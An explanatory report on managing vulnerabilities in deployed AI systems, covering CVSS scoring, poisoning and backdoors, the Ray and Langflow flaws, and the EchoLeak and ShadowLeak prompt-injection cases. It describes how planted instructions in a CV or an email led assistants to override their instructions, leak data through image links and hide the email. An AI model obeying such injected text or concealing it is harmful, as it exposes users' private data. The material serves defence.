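# Managing vulnerabilities in AI systems and meeting security rules: the problem for organisations that deploy AI

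## How vulnerability management works, and what an AI system adds

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that someone can exploit to break its security. Vulnerability management is the continuing work of finding these weaknesses, ranking them, fixing them and checking that the fixes worked. Organisations have done this for their servers and applications for decades. They rely on a public numbering system for flaws, a common scale of severity, and regular patches from the companies and volunteers who write the software.

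Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence also have to do this work, and part of it becomes harder. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers, or lets an AI agent read staff email, usually did not build the underlying model, cannot edit it and may not know what data went into it. Some weaknesses are ordinary programming errors, which a patch removes. Others come from the way models learn and read text, and for those there may be no patch. Lawmakers and regulators, especially in the European Union, have begun to set duties and deadlines for dealing with vulnerabilities, and some deadlines start to run before any fix exists.

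### One flaw from inventory to repair

A flaw in NGINX, a program that serves web pages, is a typical example of a software vulnerability. F5, which maintains NGINX, announced the flaw in October 2022. It was in the module that streams MP4 video. An attacker who could place a specially crafted audio or video file on the server, and get NGINX to process it, could corrupt the program's memory, crashing it or possibly doing worse.

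An organisation's work on a flaw like this starts with an inventory, before the flaw is announced. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) begin their cycle by identifying the organisation's assets and the software versions they run, down to individual packages and libraries. They want the inventory updated constantly, instead of through the old monthly or quarterly scans, and they want it to record who administers each asset, how much it matters to the business and what restricts changes to it. Product names alone would not have been enough for the NGINX flaw, which affected only servers with the MP4 module built in and switched on.

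Next, someone discovers the flaw. The finder may be an outside researcher, one of the software's own developers or an attacker. If attackers exploit the flaw before anyone else knows of it, security staff call it a zero-day. A researcher normally tells the maintainer privately and withholds the details until a patch is ready, which is called coordinated disclosure. Souppaya and Scarfone note that risk usually rises once a flaw is public, because more attackers then start writing exploits for it. F5 published its warning and the corrected versions, 1.22.1 and 1.23.2, together.

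Around the time of disclosure, the flaw receives a CVE identifier, a public serial number under the CVE Program, in this case CVE-2022-41741. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), including F5, assign these numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the CVE records. An administrator can use the shared number to confirm that a line in a scanner's output, F5's notice and the NVD entry all concern the same bug.

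### How a CVSS score is built

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Whoever scores a flaw answers a fixed set of questions, the base metrics, about qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and from one user's environment to the next. Under version 3.1 of the standard, the NGINX flaw gets these answers:

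| Base metric | Answer for the NGINX flaw | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local: the attacker needs access to the machine | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | High: the attacker must prepare for this particular target | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | Low: an ordinary account is enough | 0.62 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged: the direct damage stays within the vulnerable component's own security boundary | (selects the formula) |
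| Confidentiality (secrecy of data) | High loss | 0.56 |
| Integrity (correctness of data) | High loss | 0.56 |
| Availability (the service keeps running) | High loss | 0.56 |

Each answer has a fixed number, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, and the score is calculated from those numbers. The numbers for the three kinds of harm, each 0.56, combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, and multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.87. Multiplying the numbers for the four answers about how hard the attack is by a constant, 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85, gives an exploitability of 1.05. Impact and exploitability add up to 6.92, which the standard rounds up to one decimal place, giving 7.0, the lowest score in its "high" band. The same flaw would have scored 9.8 if a stranger could have exploited it across the internet with no account and no special preparation.

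Scorers publish their answers along with the number, so anyone who disagrees with the 7.0 can see which answer to dispute. The answers appear in an abbreviated line called a vector string. In the string for this flaw, AV:L means the attack vector is local and AC:H means the attack complexity is high. The other six answers follow in the same format.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification gives the same flaw a base score of 7.3. It splits the old complexity metric in two, one for the defences an attacker has to get past and one for the conditions that must already hold on the target. It also adds supplemental metrics, which give extra information but do not change the score.

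The constants are in a sense arbitrary, since they encode what a group of experts thought about severity. NIST (2022) tested the version 3 equation against the opinions of the people who maintain the standard and found a close match. This offers some reassurance about the formula, but it cannot show that a flaw scoring 9 is more likely to hurt a given organisation than one scoring 7.

The CVSS base score measures severity, and nobody should use it alone to assess risk, as the security vendor Rapid7 (2023) pointed out before version 4.0 was released. The standard has further metrics that help with assessing risk. Threat metrics (called temporal metrics in version 3.1) cover things that change, such as whether working exploit code is in circulation, and environmental metrics cover the particular user's circumstances. A score that uses base, threat and environmental metrics is labelled CVSS-BTE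 and comes much closer to measuring risk. Most published scores are base scores, because an outsider cannot know where a given company runs NGINX or what else is on the machine.

### Ranking, patching and checking

The inventory helps security teams decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, because it shows where the affected software runs. A flaw with a severity score of 7.0 on a public server that accepts video uploads deserves attention before one scored 9.8 on a test machine with no network connection. Teams also check whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. The US cyber agency CISA lists vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in its KEV catalogue, and a decision method called SSVC ranks flaws by exploitation, exposure and impact instead of by one score.

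Souppaya and Scarfone say that a risk assessment for each vulnerability is not feasible. They recommend planning responses in advance for four scenarios: routine patching, emergency patching, emergency mitigation when no patch is ready, and assets that cannot be patched.

Their guide lists four possible responses to a risk. The organisation can accept it, mitigate it, transfer it (for example, by buying insurance or moving to an online service whose vendor does the patching), or avoid it by removing the software. In that list, "mitigate" covers both patching a flaw and containing it. The difference is important for AI, so this section uses a separate word for each. Remediation removes the vulnerability, usually with a patch or an upgrade. Mitigation lowers the risk of a vulnerability that remains, for example by cutting access or permissions. An NGINX administrator who could not upgrade at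 once could have mitigated the flaw by letting only trusted staff place video files on the server, though the faulty code would still have been there. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate a flaw completely without taking away a function.

Before installing the patch, the organisation confirms that it is authentic and tests it, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. SC Media UK's *Vulnerability Management and the AI Challenge* cites Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 32 days in 2025 to fix flaws in edge devices, the equipment that faces the internet. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence compares this with the median of five days that criminals take to exploit them. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, requires critical updates within 14 days, which is still longer than the five days criminals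 take.

The cycle ends with verification, in which a person, or more often an automated tool, confirms that the patch is on the machine and has taken effect. These are separate checks because an administrator can replace the NGINX file on disk while the old, vulnerable copy keeps running in memory until a restart. Monitoring continues afterwards because a user may uninstall the patch, or a colleague may reintroduce the flaw by restoring a backup made before the patch.

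### Four assumptions

This whole procedure rests on four assumptions, all of which hold for the NGINX flaw.

The flaw can be reproduced, so F5's developers could feed the crafted file to NGINX, see the memory error, and try the same file again after the repair.

Releases before 1.22.1 and 1.23.2 contained the flaw and those two did not, so a scanner can tell whether an installation is affected by checking its version number.

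One party owns the fix. F5 maintains the code, and everyone else had only to install what it released.

The fix removes the flaw. After the upgrade the administrator can close the ticket.

Conventional software doesn't always fit these assumptions either. Vendors abandon old products, leaving nobody responsible for fixing them. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a patch can alter security settings and create a new vulnerability while fixing the old one. The cycle can handle these cases as exceptions, since it allows for unpatchable assets, rollbacks and second patches, but with AI models they become common.

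### The parts of a deployed AI system, and who can change them

An insurer's staff might use an AI assistant to handle claims. The assistant reads the claim file, looks up the policy, drafts a letter and can book an inspection. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, but it also includes a good deal of other software and data. Any of these parts can have a flaw, and for security purposes each one counts as an AI component.

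| AI component | What it does in the assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Runs on the provider's computers; the assistant sends it text over the internet | The provider. The insurer can pick among the versions on offer |
| Local model | Runs on the insurer's own machines from a downloaded file of weights, the numbers that training produced | The provider issues new weights. The insurer can replace or retrain the model, but cannot open the file and delete one bad habit |
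| Serving software | Loads the model and passes requests to it | Its maintainers write patches. Whoever runs the model installs them |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made code, for instance to assemble prompts and chain steps together | Their maintainers, often volunteers. Whoever builds the assistant upgrades them |
| Retrieval data | Policies, emails and claim files that the system looks up and adds to the model's input | The insurer's staff, and anyone who can send in a document |
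| Connectors | Link the assistant to email, calendars and databases | The connector's vendor changes the code. The insurer sets the permissions |
| Agent tools | Let the model act: send a letter, run code, book an inspection | The tool's author changes the code. The insurer decides which tools to allow |

Choosing a hosted model transfers risk to the provider, which patches the serving software without the insurer needing to know. The insurer also gives up control, because the provider can change the model's behaviour when the insurer has changed nothing, and the version number that a scanner would look for may not be visible. With a local model, the insurer knows exactly which file it runs, but has to look after everything around it.

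Retrieval data has no close equivalent in the NGINX example. A claimant who emails the insurer a PDF has written part of the model's input, even though the claimant has no account on the system and nobody at the insurer thinks of a PDF as a software change.

An organisation's legal duties depend on its role in this arrangement, and three roles recur in the rules. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built it. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. A manufacturer, a term from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, markets a product with digital elements (software, or hardware that contains it) under its own name. Suppose the insurer buys its claims assistant from a software firm, which built it on a model from an AI laboratory. The insurer is the deployer, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the laboratory is the provider of the model.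 If the firm sells the assistant as a program for customers to install, it is also a manufacturer. If the insurer puts its own brand on the assistant and sells it to brokers, it can take on a provider's or manufacturer's duties in addition to a deployer's.

An inventory of such a system should list all of these parts. A machine-readable inventory that covers models and datasets as well as software is called an AI bill of materials. Few organisations seem to be close to having one. In an early 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their AI agents, the systems that act through tools. Another 32% had out-of-date records, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The question covered only agents, so coverage of simpler AI systems could be better or worse. Systems that staff adopt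 without asking are even harder to list. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that in IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34% in the previous year's sample. IBM's sample is not a statistical one and probably leans towards companies with more mature security programmes.

### Attacks on the model itself

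Much of what goes wrong in an AI system is an ordinary software problem. AI is software and inherits the weak points of the software supply chain, as NIST (2025) observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The cycle works for a memory error in a model server just as it did for NGINX. But the taxonomy mainly covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models, and the four assumptions start to fail for these attacks.

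In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a model learns from, so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Developers of large models collect text and images from across the web, and some published datasets are just lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and put new content there. The assumption that one party owns the fix no longer holds, because the attacker controls the page, the publisher controls the list, and the provider controls the model. The deployer controls none of them. Taking the page down does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Publishing a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each item helps developers spot swapped content, but only if they check the hashes before training.

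In model poisoning, an attacker who controls a model's weights tampers with the model directly and passes it on with hidden behaviour, typically a backdoor that stays dormant until a certain word or phrase appears in the input. The flaw is very hard to reproduce because the model works normally for a tester who does not know the trigger. Scanning the model file can catch some supply-chain problems, but NIST says that finding this kind of tampering requires new methods. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Researchers have shown that some survive both fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further for their own task, and additional safety training. NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm that bad output can do.

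An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have made image classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs. The idea of affected versions doesn't work here, because the weakness lies in the patterns a model has learned, and an input that fools one model can fool others that different companies trained. There may be no faulty release to name or corrected one to install. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that AI still lacks a widely accepted way to categorise its weaknesses, comparable to CVE and CVSS for conventional software. NIST describes the existing defences as largely empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, without proof that they will stop the next attack.

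Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside a document, email or web page that the system reads on the user's behalf, so the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application for interview.

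In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the piece to correct the comparison many security professionals make between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to stop it with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately, as data that it can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise the real instructions or by marking off the untrusted passages. Filters that block known phrases help less, because an attacker can always find another wording. David C concludes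 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

The assumption that a fix removes the flaw therefore fails, and the other assumptions weaken with it. Models commonly generate text with some randomness, so an injected instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a failed attempt after an update is little evidence that the flaw is gone. Responsibility is also divided. In the insurer's case, the laboratory can train its model to resist, the software firm can stop the assistant from sending letters without a human's approval, and the insurer can limit which files it reads. David C cites a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The insurer loses some of the convenience it paid for, and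 still has to manage the vulnerability as a risk with no patch date.

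## Ray and Langflow: ordinary software flaws in AI tools

Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but many flaws in AI systems are ordinary programming or design mistakes that a patch can remove. These can still go unfixed for months or years. Ray and Langflow, two widely used open-source tools, both had flaws of this kind. Both tools accepted code over the network without checking who had sent it, so strangers could run code on other people's servers (remote code execution).

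### Ray's missing login

Ray divides AI work among a group of computers, called a cluster, because a large model may need more memory and processing power than one machine has. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says Ray's users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI. People submit work to Ray as jobs, which can contain any code.

In late 2023, researchers at Bishop Fox, Protect AI and elsewhere reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale had fixed four of them by 30 November. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray accepted jobs without requiring a password or any other proof of identity, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could run code on its machines. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8.

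Anyscale did not consider Ray's lack of authentication a vulnerability, or even a bug, according to *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray is designed to run whatever code users send. The company expects users to put the whole cluster behind a firewall, so anyone who can reach it should already have permission to run code there. Anyscale also worried that users would rely on a built-in login and neglect network security. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of security.

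This argument holds only if users keep their clusters on closed networks. But Oligo Security, a firm that sells protection for running software, found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections from any network. Depending on the rest of the setup, this could expose the dashboard to the open internet. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard of the job interface or the CVE.

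The disagreement also made the flaw harder to find. When a vendor contests a report, the CVE Program can tag the record "disputed" without ruling on who is right. Many scanners ignore disputed records, according to Oligo, so a security team could scan a vulnerable cluster and see no warning. Google's OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, had no entry for this one when Oligo looked in 2024. It now has one, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), with a note that the flaw is disputed.

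Even a scanner that includes disputed flaws can miss this one. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) names Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, and a scanner that looked only for those two versions would not flag a later release with the same open interface. For two years there was no corrected version to check for, because Anyscale had not agreed that anything needed correcting.

### Two campaigns against Ray

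Oligo announced in March 2024 that attackers were exploiting the flaw, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The oldest trace it found on a compromised cluster dated from 5 September 2023, before the CVE record existed. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, many containing several machines. Most of the clusters already had cryptocurrency miners or hidden connections through which the attackers could send commands. Mining uses a lot of computing power, and the processors in AI clusters are expensive to rent.

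Oligo also found that the machines held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would have let an attacker replace a company's models with altered ones. Oligo did not show that anyone had done this.

Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) reported that the company did acknowledge Oligo's warning that month and released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside. Users who close an opening the tool finds have mitigated the flaw, but Ray will still accept jobs from anyone inside the network.

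The attacks returned on a larger scale. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign that Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling feature to spread their mining software to every machine in a cluster, and used compromised clusters to attack others. They limited their software to about 60% of the available processing power, gave it the names of ordinary system processes, and shut down rivals' miners. They distributed their code through GitLab, a site for sharing software, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and within days they were using its competitor GitHub. The style of the code suggested to Lumelsky and Elbaz that a language model had written parts of it.

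Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and record attacks, and Lumelsky and Elbaz had confirmed only some of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. But the increase suggests that many people installing Ray either did not see Anyscale's advice to keep clusters off the internet or were not persuaded by it.

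That month, Anyscale added token authentication to Ray. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced that a cluster could now reject any request without a secret token. The feature came with Ray 2.52.0, but users had to switch it on. On 27 November, VulnCheck, a security firm that can assign CVE identifiers, assigned one to the default of leaving authentication off, with a severity score of 9.3. The identifier was withdrawn less than a week later. According to the notice in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, requested the withdrawal because the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. The identifier also overlapped with the 2023 record.

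Ray has since begun turning authentication on by default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 does this for clusters that run on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters. Users can still opt out.

### Langflow, 2025 and 2026

Langflow is a visual tool for building AI applications. A user drags boxes onto the screen, perhaps one for a language model and one for a database, and joins them into a workflow, or "flow". The boxes can contain code in Python, a programming language common in AI work. A Langflow server usually holds the keys to accounts with AI providers, cloud services and databases so that flows can use them, and anyone who takes over the server can steal those keys.

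The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function for checking whether code was valid. The function ran the code it was meant to check, without requiring a login or isolating the code from the rest of the server. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2025) dates the corrected version, 1.3.0, to 31 March 2025. The maintainers fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

The researcher Aviral Srivastava then examined that repair and found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in Langflow, as Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) recounts. The new flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a function that lets visitors run flows whose owners have made them public. A visitor could send in a substitute flow containing any code, and the server would run it. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose this time, because the function exists for people without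 accounts.

Both flaws scored 9.8. The dates for the older flaw come mainly from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and the release date of version 1.9.0 comes from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026).

| Event | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 7 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
| First reported exploitation | By 5 May 2025 | 18 March 2026 |
| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
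| Deadline for US federal civilian agencies | 26 May 2025 | 8 April 2026 |
| Corrected release | 31 March 2025 (version 1.3.0) | 14 April 2026 (version 1.9.0) |

In 2025 an attentive administrator could have installed the corrected release a week before the CVE record appeared and five weeks before the KEV listing. In 2026 the corrected release came out only after the attacks, the KEV listing and the government's deadline.

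The security company Sysdig put decoy Langflow servers online within hours of the disclosure and reported the attacks on them in *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The maintainers published their advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the first attempt on a decoy came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. Less than five hours after that, an attacker was copying passwords and keys from a decoy. Nobody had published working attack code, so the attackers had apparently built their own from the advisory's description.

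Decoys can show how quickly attackers act, but not how many real servers they take over. In the first 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from only six internet addresses. It thought that four probably belonged to one operator and two to another.

Meanwhile, administrators who tried to fix the flaw could easily have installed the wrong version. On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the security company JFrog, reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that version 1.8.2 was still exploitable, although the NVD and GitHub's advisory database both listed it as fixed and its release notes mentioned a repair. They had successfully run a published test attack against it. The maintainers' advisory correctly named 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but they had not released it yet. Anyone who upgraded to 1.8.2 and checked only the version number would have left the flaw in place without knowing it.

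A federal agency therefore had no official release it could install by 8 April to remove the flaw. It could install one of the project's daily development builds, at least one of which had withstood the test attack. It could also mitigate the flaw by switching off public flows or disconnecting the server from the internet, or it could stop using Langflow.

### More flaws, shorter deadlines

Attackers kept returning to Langflow, and from 25 June 2026 Sysdig watched one exploit CVE-2026-55255, which let any logged-in user run another user's flow. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes how the attacker then prompted the hijacked flows to leak the keys stored in them. The flaw could give one customer of a shared hosted service access to another's data, but on a server with a single owner it added nothing to what the March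 flaw already allowed.

CISA listed that flaw on 7 July and gave agencies three days to deal with it. CVE-2026-9198 followed in August and let strangers run code on Langflow servers with default settings. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026), agencies had two days to deal with this one. CISA had given them 21 days for the 2025 flaw and 14 for the one in March 2026.

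Later in August, CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from a network of servers, saw attempts to exploit an older flaw, CVE-2026-33497, from 275 internet addresses. The maintainers had fixed it in version 1.7.1, before the March flaw became public. The flaw lets a stranger read files on the server, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec advises administrators to upgrade and then replace the key, because anyone who had already copied it could still forge logins after the upgrade. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw on 1 September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts in October.

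### Why the flaws stay open

Insecure defaults are the best-supported explanation. Ray shipped without a login until late 2025, when it added one that users had to turn on. The August flaw in Langflow affected servers running with default settings. Defaults matter more in these tools than in most software because the tools are designed to run other people's code.

Default settings do the most damage on servers that anyone can reach, and a restrictive configuration can block an exploit. The Hacker News reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used an AI agent built on the DeepSeek model to look for ways into internet-facing systems. The agent tried to exploit the March 2026 Langflow flaw on one target but failed because the target's configuration was restrictive. It then looked for other flaws to exploit.

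It is harder to show that these tools start as experiments and end up in production with nobody responsible for them. Sysdig suggests that data science teams install many Langflow servers and may patch them less regularly than an IT department would, and says that companies often deploy such tools outside their normal security reviews. This is plausible, given how few organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey kept a current inventory of their AI agents, but Sysdig gives no figures on who runs the servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that many of the exposed Ray servers belonged to active start-ups, research labs and cloud-hosted AI systems. Some of those were presumably experiments, but others were doing real work.

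Frequent releases add to the workload. A team that installed Langflow 1.9.0 in April 2026 had to upgrade to 1.9.2 to fix the flaw attackers were using in June, and to 1.10.1 to fix the one CISA listed in August. By 25 August the current version was 1.11.5.

An upgrade can also break other parts of a system. With Ray 2.61, every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token, and a machine without it cannot join. Monitoring software needs the token too, unless the administrator exempts it. Ray's documentation advises users to distribute the token before upgrading. According to Oligo, Anyscale had cited this risk of breakage as a reason for postponing the login. There is no comparable evidence that fear of breakage kept anyone from upgrading Langflow.

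None of this shows that organisations patch AI tools more slowly than other software. Sysdig's figure for patching speed, a median of about 20 days, covers organisations in general. Testing the explanations properly would require following a sample of AI servers from the release of a fix to its installation, and comparing them with ordinary web servers run by the same organisations. The accounts of the Ray and Langflow attacks instead give counts of exposed servers and attempted break-ins. Attackers' continued interest in old flaws suggests that unpatched servers remain, but automated attacks take so little effort that they are worth trying even where few will succeed.

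Maintainers varied in how quickly they released fixes. Anyscale fixed four of the five reported Ray flaws within days of the CVE records, or earlier. Langflow's maintainers released a fix for the March 2026 flaw 28 days after disclosure. The two-year wait for a login in Ray came from a disagreement about who was responsible for security. During that time, even a deployer with an excellent patching process would have had no fix to install.

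### How many AI flaws attackers exploit

Ray and Langflow are not typical. Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, examined more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or roughly 50. Expel counted as evidence published demonstrations of an attack and high scores from EPSS, a system that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The share that attackers have used against a victim is therefore probably lower.

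A count like this probably also misses some attacks. Attacks that go unnoticed aren't reported, and the first ShadowRay campaign ran for nearly seven months before Oligo described it. Expel lists six exploited flaws for Langflow, out of 121. The six don't include the file-reading flaw that CrowdSec saw under attack in August or the one Arghire reported in September, though those attacks may have started after Expel's count.

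Even so, the low percentage is useful to a deployer that cannot fix everything at once. All six Langflow flaws on Expel's list arise because the software runs code or a workflow without properly checking who is asking. A team could first look for AI tools that do this and that outsiders can reach, and deal with those before the hundreds of other flaws that no one is known to have exploited.

Scanners will find only some of these flaws. Expel checked whether scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 could detect the most exploitable flaws in ten AI products. Coverage was complete for Langflow and for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. It was 33% for Flowise, a visual tool much like Langflow, and 22% for Hugging Face's software. These percentages rest on a few flaws per product, and some of Expel's totals are inconsistent, but a clean scan of a Flowise server is still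 weak evidence that it is safe.

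## EchoLeak: prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. It runs on Microsoft's computers, so customers can't inspect the server as they can when they run Ray or Langflow themselves, and they see little more than Copilot's answers. To answer a question, Copilot searches the emails and files that the person asking has permission to read. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending that person an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

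### How an email could leak a file

The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like a routine request to a colleague. The recipient did not have to click on anything. The attack took effect when the recipient later asked Copilot about something else (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Copilot searched for relevant material, picked up the attacker's email along with internal documents, and passed them all to the language model. The model followed the planted instructions, took sensitive details from the documents and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.

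Microsoft had defences against attacks like this, but EchoLeak got past them. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection checked incoming text but let through an email that seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing a link. The display program loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other sites on request.

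Programmers can fix the last two mistakes. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has begun removing such links and embedded images from outside content, and has reportedly added options that keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. The classifier is harder to fix because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft, which is a CNA, gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, while the NVD gave it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows both assessments, which match on six of the eight base metrics. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the user. They also both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and found no effect on availability.

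Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about scope and integrity. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary and that there was a low loss of integrity. The NVD found neither. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing the scope rating alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the low loss of integrity accounts for the rest of the difference. Microsoft's scope rating makes sense if Copilot is a separate component from the mailbox and file store, while the NVD's makes sense if they are all one service.

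The difference hardly mattered to customers, who could not act on either score because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when the record appeared on 11 June 2025. CVSS base scores don't reflect whether a fix exists, but one of the temporal metrics does, and Microsoft used it to record an official fix. On 16 November 2026, the EPSS estimate of the chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days was still about 7%, higher than for 94% of the flaws EPSS covers. A security team that ranked its work by EPSS alone would put EchoLeak near the top of its list 18 months after Microsoft fixed it.

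### A fix that customers could not check

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Microsoft had made initial repairs by April and completed the fix on its servers in May. It told customers in June that they did not need to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

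In some ways, this repair went better than Langflow's. Microsoft could update the service for everyone, so no customer stayed on an old release or installed the wrong one. But customers unknowingly used a vulnerable assistant for about four months after the report, and nobody outside Microsoft could have shortened that time.

Customers also had no way to confirm the fix. The CVE record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" and gives the affected version as a dash, so a scanner has no version number to compare. A customer could send itself the published attack to see whether Copilot still leaked data, but a failed attempt would show only that this wording did not work on that occasion.

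Customers would have found it even harder to tell whether an attacker had used the flaw. The user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and the planted instructions told Copilot not to mention the email. The image request went to a Microsoft address, so it would probably have looked normal in the customer's network logs. A customer could search its mailboxes for suspicious messages, but only Microsoft was in a good position to see what Copilot had retrieved and why.

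*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email with hidden instructions made the research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit the attacker's website. The agent made that visit from the provider's servers, so the customer's browsers and security software might not have recorded even the network request. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. They had demonstrated the attack, but there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

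Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak may well be right, since the researchers reported the flaw privately and no victim has come forward, but customers have to take it on trust. A customer can ask Microsoft which logs it checked and how far back they went, and keep the reply as evidence.

### Why prompt injection persists

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data out of an AI system in production. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in Copilot from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found inside a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and Aim Security found EchoLeak six months later.

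Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that these attacks recur wherever a system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send data out. Copilot had all three capabilities, as do many of the assistants that companies buy, because these capabilities are much of what makes an assistant useful.

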